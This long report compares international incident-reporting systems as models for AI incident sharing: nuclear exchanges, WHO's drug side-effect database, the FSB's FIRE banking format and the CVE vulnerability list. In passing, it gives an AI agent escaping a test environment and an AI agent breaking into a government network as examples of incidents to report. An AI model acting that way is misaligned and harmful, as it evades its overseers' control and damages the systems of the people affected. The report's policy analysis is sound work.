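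Moscow did not at first tell other countries about the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. That September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a country to promptly notify any state that a significant release of radioactivity could reach, either directly or through the IAEA. The country must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then send updates. These notices are meant to warn people downwind before the causes have been analyzed.

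In 1990 the IAEA and NEA also introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which gives the public a single number for how serious an event is. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Three Mile Island is rated 5, and Chernobyl and the 2011 Fukushima disaster are both rated 7.

### Why operators have their own system

The companies and state organisations that run nuclear plants also responded to Chernobyl, by forming the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Organisers said that nearly all of the roughly 150 operators, from 31 countries, gathered in Moscow in May 1989 to sign its charter, the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms* reported. WANO had regional centres in Moscow, Paris, Tokyo and Atlanta from the start. It copied many of its programmes from an operators' institute that the American industry founded after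 Three Mile Island, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*.

This gave nuclear power four international channels with different users.

| Channel | Who reports | Main purpose | Who can read the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS | National coordinators, voluntarily | Learning among regulators and technical experts | Authorised users |
| Early Notification Convention | The state responsible for the accident, by law | Warning countries that fallout could reach | States that could be affected, and the IAEA |
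| INES | National officials | Explaining how serious an event is | Anyone |
| WANO | Plant operators | Learning among operators | Members |

Plant managers, like pilots, have reason to be more candid with people who cannot punish them than with a regulator, who can shut down their reactor. Regulators can't depend on what the industry chooses to tell them, so they need their own exchange of incident reports.

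The systems differ in who can see their information. Authorised regulators and operators can read IRS reports but the public cannot, which the two agencies say encourages openness about mistakes. WANO's information is private to its members, so a regulator may not see it either. The NEA found that this made it difficult for industry and government systems to exchange information, and that the two might be duplicating work.

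The two exchanges have remained useful to each other's members because they do not compete for the same users. WANO's regional structure also lets members change political alignment without leaving WANO. The Chornobyl plant in Ukraine belonged to the Moscow centre from 1989 and later moved to the Paris centre, according to Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre*.

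### Late reports and repeated failures

An NEA task group that reviewed the nuclear systems in 2006 found that these shared systems had many of the same problems as incompatible regimes. Some governments reported only very serious events, while others also reported minor ones. Reports came late, especially where officials had to translate them or had few staff. They often described the event without saying whether anyone had fixed the problem. The textbook *Nuclear Safety* adds that the number of reports a country sends is often out of proportion to the number of plants it runs.

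The task group recommended moving every system online, conducting peer reviews of national programmes, and creating a board to oversee the different exchanges. IAEA staff also check the coding of IRS reports to make it more consistent. These measures are sensible, but nobody can force a coordinator to decide that an embarrassing event is of international interest.

No one can make the recipients of a report act on it, either. The NEA and IAEA found that members were still reporting events in 2015–2017 that resembled earlier ones, which suggested that plants had not always applied the lessons. Fukushima is a more serious example. In December 1999, a storm flooded the Blayais nuclear plant in France and disabled some of its safety equipment. Engineers elsewhere could read about it, but eleven years later Fukushima's operator still had emergency generators and electrical equipment in places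 that the tsunami flooded.

### How well does the analogy fit AI?

Aviation is a natural model for AI incident sharing, and Singapore's proposal draws on it. Critics reply that aviation has only a few aircraft makers, accidents that everyone can recognise, and a treaty body that existed before governments began to share data.

The small number of manufacturers makes it easier to act on a report. If investigators find a fault in an airliner, they can go to one company that knows every aircraft of that model, and regulators can ground those it hasn't repaired. AI is more like aviation in this respect than the critics allow, since a few companies make the most capable models and can change them for all their customers at once. But nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded and modified. Harm can also depend on what a customer has connected the model to, which its developer may not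 know.

Wei and Heim suggest agricultural pesticides as a closer comparison for harm spread across society. Farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and several government agencies each see part of the evidence, so the United States has many reporting systems instead of one. An AI exchange that collected reports only from developers would miss much of what users and victims know.

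It is easier to tell what counts as an accident in aviation than in AI, although borderline cases are less clear than the critics suggest. IATA counts damage as an accident when it exceeds $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower. It has not adjusted the dollar figure for inflation since 2005, so the definition now includes less severe damage. ICAO has had to publish a flow chart to help countries tell a serious incident from an ordinary one. But aviation investigators usually have wreckage and flight recorders to examine, whereas a person harmed by an automated decision may never learn that AI was involved. Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

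The nuclear system is the better precedent for AI failures that hurt nobody, such as an agent escaping from a test environment. Its members look for *precursors*, minor events that could lead to something worse. IAEA's *Improving the International System for Operating Experience Feedback* (2008) says precursors nearly always come before a serious accident. Members can share a report about a faulty generator before anyone needs the generator in an emergency.

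AI's lack of a treaty body is a disadvantage, but not necessarily a decisive one. The nuclear exchange began as a voluntary arrangement among friendly countries without a safety treaty. When they wanted to include the Soviet bloc, they could use the IAEA, which both sides had belonged to since 1957. A group of friendly countries could start an AI exchange this way too, but to include rivals they would need a body that both the United States and China were willing to use.

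Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle. A report on a stuck valve gives a rival country little advantage, but a detailed account of how an AI agent broke into a government network could help someone else do the same. Governments may therefore withhold the information that would be most useful for preventing a repeat.

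## Can many databases work as one if they share a format?

VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected drug side effects, has taken in roughly 9,000 reports a day over the past five years, about twice as many each day as the nuclear exchange collected in almost four decades. Drug regulators in the United States, the European Union and Japan also keep their own databases, but they can exchange cases because they record them in the same format. Financial regulators are now trying to do the same for cyberattacks on banks.

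### How the medicines system grew

Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children before its makers began withdrawing it in 1961. In 1968 the WHO started a pilot programme to pool reports of side effects from ten countries that already had national reporting systems. Since 1978 a Swedish foundation, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, has run the programme's operations under an agreement between Sweden and the WHO.

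VigiBase held a little over three million reports when the programme had 86 member countries. By January 2026 it held 44 million from 160 countries, according to *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026). The Uppsala Monitoring Centre counts more than 180 member countries and regions, so some members may not have sent any reports yet. Each member's health ministry or a similar authority sets up a national centre, which must send in reports regularly.

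Pooling helps most with rare events. Few patients take the cancer drug gemcitabine together with a blood thinner, so *Haemorrhagic event reporting with concomitant gemcitabine and warfarin* used VigiBase to study bleeding among them. Any single country would have had too few useful reports.

### One report on its way to Uppsala

The common format has two main parts. E2B specifies the fields of an electronic case report, and MedDRA is a dictionary of medical terms for filling them in. Both come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on technical rules for medicines.

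Suppose a 67-year-old woman in Seville takes a new antibiotic for a chest infection, and nine days later her skin turns yellow. Her doctor suspects the drug and reports the case to the Spanish medicines agency. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) lists many of the E2B fields that the agency would fill in. Her age goes in D.2.2 and her sex in D.5. G.k.1 records the role of each drug. The antibiotic is "suspect", and the blood pressure pill she has taken for years is "concomitant", meaning she was taking it at the time. Other fields record why the antibiotic was prescribed and the nine days between taking it and the reaction.

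The doctor's own description goes in one field and a MedDRA code in another. One coder might pick "jaundice" and another "hepatitis", depending on how they read the doctor's notes. MedDRA has five levels, from very specific terms up to whole organ systems. "Jaundice" and "hepatitis" both belong to the group for liver and bile duct disorders, so an analyst who searches that group will find the case either way. A separate dictionary from Uppsala, WHODrug, links the antibiotic's Spanish brand name to its active substance.

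The Spanish agency gives the case a number and sends it to EudraVigilance, the EU's database, which forwards a copy to Uppsala. If the manufacturer also sells the antibiotic in the United States, American law may require it to send a report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Every sender can add its own case number, but E2B has a field for earlier senders' numbers. If every sender fills it in, an analyst can tell that all these records describe the same woman.

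The authorities can therefore share cases without merging their databases or giving up control over who sees them. After removing duplicates, Panajotovikj and Mestres found about 11.1 million reports in both VigiBase and the FDA's main database, more than half of the FDA's total. Only about 8% of Japan's reports matched any in the American databases or VigiBase. The true overlap could be larger, because the comparison matched reports by their contents and could miss copies that differed in several details.

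### Duplicates, local habits and missing reports

If the woman's daughter also tells the manufacturer, it may file its own report without knowing the Spanish case number. VigiBase would then contain two reports that seem to describe different women with jaundice. A few such duplicates can make a harmless drug look suspicious or distract reviewers from a dangerous one.

The field for earlier case numbers is less useful for finding duplicates than it should be. Barrett and colleagues could use it to link only about 65,000 pairs of reports in all of VigiBase. In an early check, about a quarter of the pairs it linked were not duplicates. Some authorities number their cases with plain digits, so two unrelated cases can have the same number.

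Uppsala therefore also uses software that looks for possible duplicate reports. The older version gave extra weight to a match on a drug that was rare worldwide. That made sense in most countries, but where doctors often prescribed the drug, it made unrelated patients look like the same person. One African country had 19,042 reports, and removing the suspected duplicates would have deleted almost 5,700 of them. Barrett and colleagues had a doctor check 15 of the suspected pairs, and none were duplicates. Their new version uses each country's own reporting rates and would delete 286 reports from that country. Of 15 pairs checked from the new version, six were real duplicates.

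Across all drug reports, only 54% of the pairs the new version flagged were real duplicates, and it found between 40% and 86% of the known duplicates, depending on the test set. Privacy rules make duplicates harder to identify. VigiBase no longer has patients' initials, and national centres often know details that they do not pass on, so even a careful reader in Uppsala cannot recognise every duplicate.

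Some duplicates are easier to stop before anyone files them. When a medical journal describes a side effect, several companies that sell the drug may each report the same patient. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) describes a service that reads the journals on the companies' behalf. In ten years, the service has created over 58,000 cases that companies would otherwise have had to enter themselves, often more than once.

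Organisations also use the same fields differently. Some used to enter 1 January when they knew only the year, so Barrett and colleagues had to ignore that date when comparing reports. Consumers wrote 53% of the reports in the FDA's main database, while physicians wrote 71% of those in Japan's. Switzerland and Austria have similar electronic forms, but *Cross-national disparities in drug interaction reporting and assessment between Switzerland and Austria* found that the two countries report and assess harmful drug combinations differently.

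A common format also cannot make people report. Excluding reports on COVID-19 vaccines, 44% of VigiBase reports come from the Americas and only 1.6% from the WHO's African region. As in aviation, the number of reports is therefore a poor measure of safety. Regulators can use VigiBase to spot a possible danger, but not to calculate how often a drug causes harm.

### One cyberattack, many forms

Banks had the opposite problem, with plenty of reporting duties but no common format. If criminals locked the payment system of a bank with offices in London, Frankfurt, Mumbai and New York, its prudential supervisor would want to know whether the bank was still sound, while a consumer regulator would ask which customers couldn't reach their money. The central bank would worry about missed payments spreading to other banks, and a cybersecurity agency would want technical traces of the attackers. Each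 authority wrote its own form, often before anyone considered how the forms would work together.

In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) cites a US government count of 13 incident forms and 10 reporting websites. Only three of the federal agencies that require reports accept another agency's form. Healey argues that attempts to harmonise reporting rules will fail until governments decide what each report is for, because a report's purpose determines its deadline and fields.

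When developing FIRE, its common reporting format, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) started with the fields instead, asking authorities which items they needed. It judged that more than 80% of these would take little or moderate effort to design. This is some evidence against Healey, since authorities with different purposes evidently want much of the same information. But it doesn't cover deadlines, which FIRE does not address.

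Under FIRE, a bank reports an incident in three phases. The initial report has 19 essential items, the intermediate one 33 and the final one 48, according to *FIRE Field Reference*, an unofficial guide. For example, the type of incident is optional in the initial report, when the bank may not yet know whether it is dealing with an attack or a faulty update, but essential in the final one. The remaining items are optional in every phase unless an authority makes them essential. An authority that adds its own items no longer fully follows FIRE, because each addition brings back some of the extra work the format is meant to remove.

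FIRE's designers usually left existing disagreements between national laws in place. They looked for a common list of types of financial institution but found none suitable, and many countries had already written their own categories into law. Under FIRE, a bank therefore states which classification it is using and its category within it. A computer can read both entries without having to match a "credit institution" in one country to a "depository institution" in another.

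FIRE treats reporting thresholds the same way. It has a field for what triggered the report but sets no common trigger.

### Adoption in Britain and the relation to DORA

The FSB cannot make any country use FIRE. The Financial Stability Board (2025) reported broad support in its consultation, which drew 16 responses from across the financial industry. But most respondents would have fewer forms to fill in under FIRE, so their support was weak evidence that regulators would adopt it.

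As of late 2026, Britain is the clearest adopter of FIRE. In March its three financial authorities published coordinated rules on incident reporting. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, says in *PS7/26* (2026) that it changed its fields to reflect the final version of FIRE. It also replaced three separate reports with one form that a bank updates as it learns more. A bank can use a single website to send this form to both the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, which protects consumers and markets.

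The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) agreed on what counts as an operational incident, and neither expects firms to report near misses, but their reporting thresholds differ. The PRA wants reports of incidents that threaten the financial system, a firm's soundness or the protection of insurance customers, while the FCA is also concerned with harm to consumers more generally. A bank therefore has one form but must apply two tests to decide who should receive it. The rules take effect on 18 March 2027, so nobody knows yet how much work they will save.

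The EU's own system, under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), began to apply in January 2025, three months before the FSB finished FIRE. DORA also has initial, intermediate and final reports, but its deadlines are different. A bank must send the first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major. British regulators want a report as soon as reasonably practicable and expect it within 24 hours of the bank deciding the incident meets their threshold.

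DORA also uses many numerical thresholds, such as the share of customers affected. Some firms asked the Prudential Regulation Authority for similar thresholds, but it refused because the same incident can be serious for one firm and minor for another. The bank in the example might have to report the attack in Frankfurt because it affected enough customers, while its managers in London decide that it threatens neither the bank nor the financial system.

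The similarities should still save some effort. Linklaters' *UK firms given one year to prepare* describes firms fitting the British rules into processes they built for DORA. The FSB notes that even if no country adopted FIRE, banks could translate their own records into it and from there into each country's form. FIRE would then work as a gateway, and the banks would pay for the translation.

### What each system needed

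The medicines programme had a permanent host early on, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which has about 200 staff, funds itself and supplies members with software and the WHODrug dictionary. Members had pooled reports for decades before the E2B format appeared in the 1990s. According to *VigiBase* (2026), the programme helped to harmonise the data in side-effect reports. Drug companies also had a commercial reason to want common rules, since they sold the same products in many countries and had to send reports to all of them.

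FIRE has a published specification and free files for building reporting software, but no central database. The FSB collects no incident reports, and its one planned follow-up is a workshop in 2027. Without reports in one place, misunderstandings are harder to find. Analysts in Uppsala could see that 1 January was often not a real date because they had millions of reports together. If two banking authorities interpret a FIRE field differently, they could go years without noticing.

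Banking authorities have good reasons not to pool everything. An incident report can describe a weakness that the bank hasn't fixed yet, and a central collection would be a tempting target for attackers. FIRE is also less than two years old, and at that age the WHO's programme was still a pilot among ten countries.

The table compares how far each has got with the four layers of interoperability.

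| Layer | Medicines | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Legal definitions and thresholds | Many common definitions, but reporting duties still differ | Each authority sets its own threshold |
| Data format and taxonomy | Shared by most large databases, with different versions and local habits | Available to all, but few authorities have committed to it |
| Channel and recipient | National centres send reports to Uppsala | Banks report to each authority, and FIRE adds no channel between countries |
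| Willingness to rely on another's report | Regulators use each other's cases but usually make their own decisions | FIRE does not cover it |

Medicines are ahead on legal definitions largely because the ICH works on definitions as well as data fields. It recently revised its guideline on reporting side effects after a drug is on sale. The revision added three options to an E2B field, and the European Medicines Agency is updating its guidance to match. The FSB has a dictionary of cyber terms but leaves each authority to decide which incidents banks must report.

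Regulators rely on each other most inside the EU. Member states have divided up the monitoring of 1,695 active substances, so one country watches each substance for new dangers on behalf of the rest. They can do this because they share a body of law and a safety committee. A regulator outside the EU may receive the same reports in the same format and still decide for itself whether a drug needs a new warning.

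## How did one list of software flaws become the world's reference?

The common reference in computer security is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each known flaw in software or hardware a number and a short description. It contains much less detail than the shared formats in medicines and finance. In December 2021 engineers around the world rushed to fix a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program. Newspapers called the flaw Log4Shell, but patch notes, scanning tools and government warnings all used CVE-2021-44228. Anyone could search for that number and find what a supplier in California and an agency in Japan had published about the flaw.

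A CVE number identifies a software flaw that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has, so it does not record an incident. One flaw can lead to thousands of incidents, and some incidents involve no flaw, as when a thief logs in with a stolen password. CVE is therefore good evidence about how a common reference forms, but weaker evidence about how to get organisations to admit harm.

### One flaw, three names

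In the late 1990s the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that does technical work for the US government, was trying to combine the output of its own security tools. Mann and Christey (1999) explain in *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* that this was difficult because different sources named and grouped flaws differently. One flaw, known since 1991, let outsiders into a shared file system by guessing file identifiers. A database called X-Force listed it as "nfs-guess", while a scanner labelled it "NFS file handle guessing check". CERT, an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University, covered it along with other flaws in an advisory titled "SunOS NFS Jumbo and fsirand Patches". Someone had to read all three descriptions to see that they included the same flaw.

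MITRE also couldn't tell how complete any tool was. For that one file system, the scanner had 13 checks, each citing the same six CERT advisories, while a search of one database returned 20 entries and a search of another returned 4.

Translating directly between *n* databases takes one mapping for each pair, or *n*(*n* − 1)/2 in total, so fifty databases need 1,225 mappings. If everyone instead maps their own database to one common list, fifty databases need only 50. In Mann and Christey's example, scanner check 7009 and X-Force entry 77 both match flaw CE1 on the common list, so they must match each other, and nobody has to compare them directly.

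This kind of gateway loses some precision. The CERT advisory covers other flaws besides CE1, so it only partly matches the scanner check. If A overlaps B and B overlaps C, A and C may still have nothing in common. Mann and Christey accepted the loss because hardly anyone was maintaining the direct mappings anyway.

### Why the thin list won

Mann and Christey found no suitable existing database, though adopting one would have been simpler. X-Force was among the most complete, but it belonged to a security company whose copyright ruled out free distribution. Scanner databases listed only the flaws their scanners tested for, and CERT wrote only about widespread or high-risk flaws. Choosing any of these would also have meant asking its owner's competitors to build on it.

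Mann and Christey proposed that each entry have only a unique name and enough description to tell it apart from the others, leaving out nearly everything that people could disagree about. This was partly a lesson from their own attempt to record which operating systems each flaw affected. Listing every version would have taken an overwhelming amount of testing, and the alternative they considered was to list just four broad families. They doubted that a whole industry could agree on even this field. Similarly, Lavoisier and colleagues listed 33 chemical elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev's periodic table organised them.

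A bare number creates very little distributional conflict, because a scanner company could keep its private database and severity ratings and just add a column of CVE numbers. This also made it much easier for the list to spread. In the earlier model of a common scheme, a jurisdiction had to give up its own system to join, and joining was worthwhile only once 70% of the others had done so. If members keep their own system and add the common number, joining is worthwhile once the share of members exceeds *c*/*b*, the cost of joining divided by the value of full compatibility. With the same numbers, that threshold is 20%, and adding a column probably costs less than the model assumed.

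Mann and Christey wrote that the list also had to be "politically" sharable, which they thought might eventually require a single neutral authority. MITRE itself sold no scanners. According to the CVE Program's *History*, the working group behind the first 321 entries grew into a 19-member editorial board, and the list opened to the public in September 1999. Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000) reported that security companies immediately announced compatible products and that a senior CERT analyst called CVE "a scientific necessity". Each announcement gave other companies a reason to expect that the list would last.

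Some suppliers were unconvinced. *The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy* (Doty, 1999) quotes Marcus Ranum, whose company made intrusion detection software. Ranum thought the list was a good start but too basic, and did not plan to adapt the company's alerts to it unless customers demanded it. Adapting them would have meant adding over 500 entries to CVE.

By 2002 the list was widely accepted in the industry, according to Mell and Grance's *Use of the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Vulnerability Naming Scheme*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guidance also encouraged federal agencies to favour compatible products, so a very large customer was encouraging adoption too. We therefore cannot conclude from this history that the list's thinness alone would have been enough.

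A fuller free database had a harder time. Volunteers opened the Open Source Vulnerability Database in 2004, recorded many flaws that CVE lacked, and closed it in 2016 after years of complaining that companies used the data without helping. It had no government sponsor, so the comparison with CVE is imperfect, but fuller records take more work. In *VDB Woes*, Jericho (2026) names the time that analysis takes and the fact that the work never ends as the two biggest hurdles for any such database.

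### From a report to a number

Several hundred organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, can assign identifiers to flaws within an agreed scope. Most are companies that number flaws in their own products, and others include national response teams and research groups. If a researcher reports a flaw in a router to its manufacturer, and the manufacturer is an authority, it reserves the next available number while its engineers write a fix. It then publishes a record with a description, the affected product and a link to more information. If the manufacturer isn't an authority, the researcher can go to another one whose scope covers the router, or to an authority of last resort.

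Other organisations add to the record. NIST runs the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which takes in new CVE records within about an hour. Analysts then add severity scores and affected versions (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). The usual severity score runs from 0 to 10 and combines how easily an attacker could use the flaw with how much damage would follow. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which pays for CVE, keeps a separate catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

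Because the scores are separate from the names, people can argue about a flaw's score without changing its name. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that exposed passwords and encryption keys on web servers, scored only 5.0 under the second version of the scoring system and 7.5 under the third, but its name remained CVE-2014-0160.

In January 2026 the CVE Board (2026), which advises the programme, discussed a pilot that would let suppliers add a statement to someone else's record saying whether their own products have the flaw. The Board also heard that staff would soon put the dates in old records into one format, because they had become inconsistent over 26 years even though the records hold little information.

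### The database that fell behind

Hundreds of authorities share the work of assigning CVE numbers, but the NVD relied on one team to add the details, and that team could not keep up. CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). NIST's analysts added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. The backlog still grew from 13,000 in February 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025, according to The Record's *Inspector general finds NIST mistakes have made vulnerability database ineffective*.

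In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to complete every record. It now prioritizes flaws that attackers are known to have used, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in other critical software. It moved the existing backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled". It also stopped routinely calculating its own severity score when the numbering authority had already supplied one.

*Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, 2026) blamed the database's backlog on how NIST ran it. NIST's defenders blamed budget cuts (CSO Online, *US government report slams NIST for NVD backlog*, 2026). Both probably contributed, but even with better management, NIST would have faced a sharp increase in reported flaws. In April 2026 a Cisco engineer forecast about 70,000 new CVEs for the year (Infosecurity Magazine,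 *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026), but the count had passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). AI tools are finding many of the additional flaws.

CVE numbers kept appearing while the NVD fell behind, which is a good argument for keeping the common name separate from the analysis. But users also discovered how much they had depended on the analysis. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) quotes Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers, as saying that a growing share of new records have no machine-readable product name. A hospital's scanner can't easily match such a record to the software on the hospital's machines, so a person has to match it by hand.

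CISA published a plan for better records in September 2026. More detailed records would help, but Mann and Christey had warned that every additional field is another thing to disagree about. Requiring more fields could also discourage small organisations from becoming numbering authorities, so it may be safer to require only a few fields and let others add the rest.

### One day from expiry

On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its government contract to run CVE would expire the next day. It told KrebsOnSecurity that the website would stay up but no new CVEs would appear after 16 April (*Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database*, 2025). Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported that CISA extended the contract late on the 15th. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reported that the contract was worth $57.8 million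 and that the extension ran for 11 months, to 16 March 2026.

The two organisations described the cause differently. CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, Hartman, said there had been "no funding issue" but a problem of contract administration. MITRE's Yosry Barsoum said CISA had "identified incremental funding" to keep the programme going, which is hard to reconcile with Hartman's account. Six weeks later the CVE Board (2025) was still collecting questions about the funding to send to its sponsor.

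The second deadline passed without a crisis. CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract, and Board members heard in January 2026 that there would be no "funding cliff" in March. According to sources in CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026), CVE had previously competed for whatever was left in CISA's budget and now had a protected line in it. One source, Board member Pete Allor, had little reason to flatter the existing arrangement because he had helped found a possible replacement for it. But he was describing his understanding of the deal, since MITRE has refused to show Board members the contract. The contract's price and length remain secret.

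A worldwide default can therefore rest on one government's budget. The United States has been CVE's only funder since the program began, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* points out. The money never stopped, so the scare doesn't show how quickly a default collapses without it. Numbering authorities could have kept assigning their reserved numbers for a while, and anyone can copy the public list. A single place to publish new records and settle disputes would have been harder to replace.

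Changing the funder would not necessarily fix this. CISA argues that private organisations would face conflicts of interest, although it has an obvious interest in keeping the programme. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a plan to write CISA's role into US law, which would make the programme harder to neglect but tie it more closely to Washington. Officials later warned against rigid rules that would make the programme harder to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

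### Which alternatives keep the number?

Two possible successors appeared on the day the contract was due to expire. Members of the CVE Board announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to take up MITRE's work, and Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, launched the Global CVE Allocation System (GCVE), as The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* reported. If MITRE had stopped, everyone who relied on CVE would have had to guess which successor the others would follow, just as Schelling's shoppers would have to guess between two signs.

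The Foundation wanted to change who ran CVE and how it was funded, but keep the CVE numbers. It has been reconsidering its plans since the new contract.

A 2022 EU law required the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to build the European Union Vulnerability Database. It opened in May 2025, so many people mistook it for a response to the scare. The database gives each flaw a European number and lists the CVE number beside it. ENISA is also a CVE numbering authority and says it remains committed to the programme.

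GCVE makes a bigger change by letting authorities issue numbers under their own policies without asking anyone for a block, whereas CVE authorities follow central rules. GCVE's *Global CVE Allocation System Announced* (2025) reserves authority number 0 for CVE, so Log4Shell becomes GCVE-0-2021-44228. The vulnerability database VulDB assigns numbers under both systems. Its GCVE authority number is 100, so its entry 305076 becomes GCVE-100-305076, according to VulDB's *Global CVE Allocation System*. According to a later GCVE presentation, GCVE recommends CVE's record format but does not require it.

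| Scheme | A flaw that already has a CVE number | A new flaw without one |
|---|---|---|
| CVE Foundation | Would keep the number | Would get a CVE number |
| European database | Gets a European number as well | Can have a European number alone |
| GCVE | Keeps the number after the prefix GCVE-0 | Can get a number from any GCVE authority |

All three keep existing CVE numbers, so none of them has recreated the confusion of 1999 for flaws already on the list. New flaws could still cause trouble, so reusing CVE numbers protects interoperability only if the rivals also cross-reference what they add. Suppose a researcher gets a GCVE number for a flaw in a router, and the manufacturer, unaware of this, later publishes the same flaw under a CVE number. Until somebody links the two records, a scanner that reads only CVE will miss the earlier warning, and a database that reads both may count two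 flaws.

Laws could affect CVE's role as the common reference more than rival databases do. According to CSO Online, there is talk of amending the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, to refer to an ENISA identifier instead of CVE. Companies could still list both identifiers, but the European one would have legal force. If other governments did the same, CVE might remain in use mainly as a way to match their official identifiers to one another.

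### China's early reports

China has kept its own lists for years while still cross-referencing CVE. An arm of the Ministry of State Security, the country's civilian intelligence service, runs CNNVD, and the national computer emergency team runs CNVD. Each list has its own numbers but also gives the CVE number where one exists, so foreign analysts can match the records.

The worry is about what China publishes and when. The security company Recorded Future found in 2017 that CNNVD was usually faster than the American database, taking an average of 13 days to list a flaw after its first disclosure, compared with 33. But it was much slower with some dangerous flaws, and Recorded Future suspected the ministry was first considering them for its own hacking. In 2018 the company found that CNNVD had since changed the publication dates of at least 267 of the late entries, which hid the delay. The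 changed dates are stronger evidence for that suspicion than the delays, because analysts might have innocent reasons to take longer over a serious flaw, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason to backdate the entry.

A rule in force since September 2021 gives the government information even earlier. Companies must report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. The rule also restricts publication before a fix is ready and bars people from giving undisclosed details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Soon after the rule took effect, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the Log4Shell flaw to the American foundation that maintains Log4j. The ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba for six months because the company had not promptly told the government.

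In 2022 Microsoft said that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws and that this "likely" reflected the new rule. The evidence is circumstantial, since the hackers could have found the flaws themselves or bought them, and outsiders can't see who reads the reports. Other governments also want early or exclusive knowledge of flaws. The US National Security Agency kept a Windows flaw secret for years, until someone stole and released the agency's tool for exploiting it. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, companies must report a flaw within 24 hours, but only if attackers are already exploiting it.

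China's lists suggest that rivals can reuse a common identifier without breaking interoperability, even where they distrust each other. They also show that a common identifier does little to prevent secrecy. If a company tells its government about a flaw in March and the public record appears in June, every database can use that record, but it comes too late to warn anyone attacked in April.

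## Does sharing reports make rules converge?

Chinese and American lists of software flaws share CVE numbers, but China still made its own rules on reporting flaws. Countries can therefore keep a common record without common rules. A common record could make common rules more likely in several ways, but this is harder to establish because the countries that share records may be the ones that already agree.

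### From a shared report to a changed law

The simplest way for rules to converge is copying. An official writing a reporting law needs a list of categories, and it saves work to use one that companies already have software for. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority changed its fields to match FIRE, the common format for financial incidents, but kept its own reporting threshold.

Something similar happened in environmental policy. *Environmental Policy Convergence* (Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer, 2008) followed 40 policies in 24 industrialised countries. On average, 11% of the countries had a given policy in 1970 and 78% in 2000. Treaties and EU law explain much of this increase. The study also measured how long each pair of countries had belonged to the same international bodies, and how much contact those bodies involved. Pairs with more contact became more alike in which policies they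 had, but not in the exact limits they set, such as how much carbon monoxide a car could emit. On those limits they may even have drifted slightly apart. There were exceptions. Hungary, for example, copied Germany's limits on heavy metals in water although no international rule required it.

If incident reporting works the same way, exchanging reports would spread the idea of a reporting duty and the headings on the form, but leave reporting thresholds roughly unchanged.

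A dramatic accident can also push governments towards common rules, because each knows that all the others saw it. Governments adopted the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl. An exchange could create the same shared awareness of less famous events, but confidentiality makes this harder. A regulator who reads in the nuclear exchange about a flooded French plant doesn't know which other regulators have read the report, or whether it worried them. Members could address this by publishing a joint account of the few worst cases and keeping the rest private.

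The people who read and classify the reports may come to think alike. Political scientists call such a group an *epistemic community*. Haas (1992) defines it as a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes the problems in their field, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. When ministers don't understand a problem, they ask these experts to explain it. If experts in different countries give the same explanation, their governments may come to want the same rule without bargaining over it.

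People who have spent years sorting reactor failures by cause probably share standards of evidence. It is less clear that they share a policy aim, or that ministers consult them. Haas also accepts that power limits what experts can achieve. In the same journal issue, John Ikenberry studied the economists who helped plan the settlement after the Second World War, and found that expert agreement was possible only on matters removed from politics. Such matters probably include the fields on a reporting form, but not the thresholds for reporting.

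It is hard to say how often expert agreement changes policy. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, notes that most research has looked at groups of scientists, one case at a time. If researchers pick cases because experts were influential, they will not learn how often governments ignore experts.

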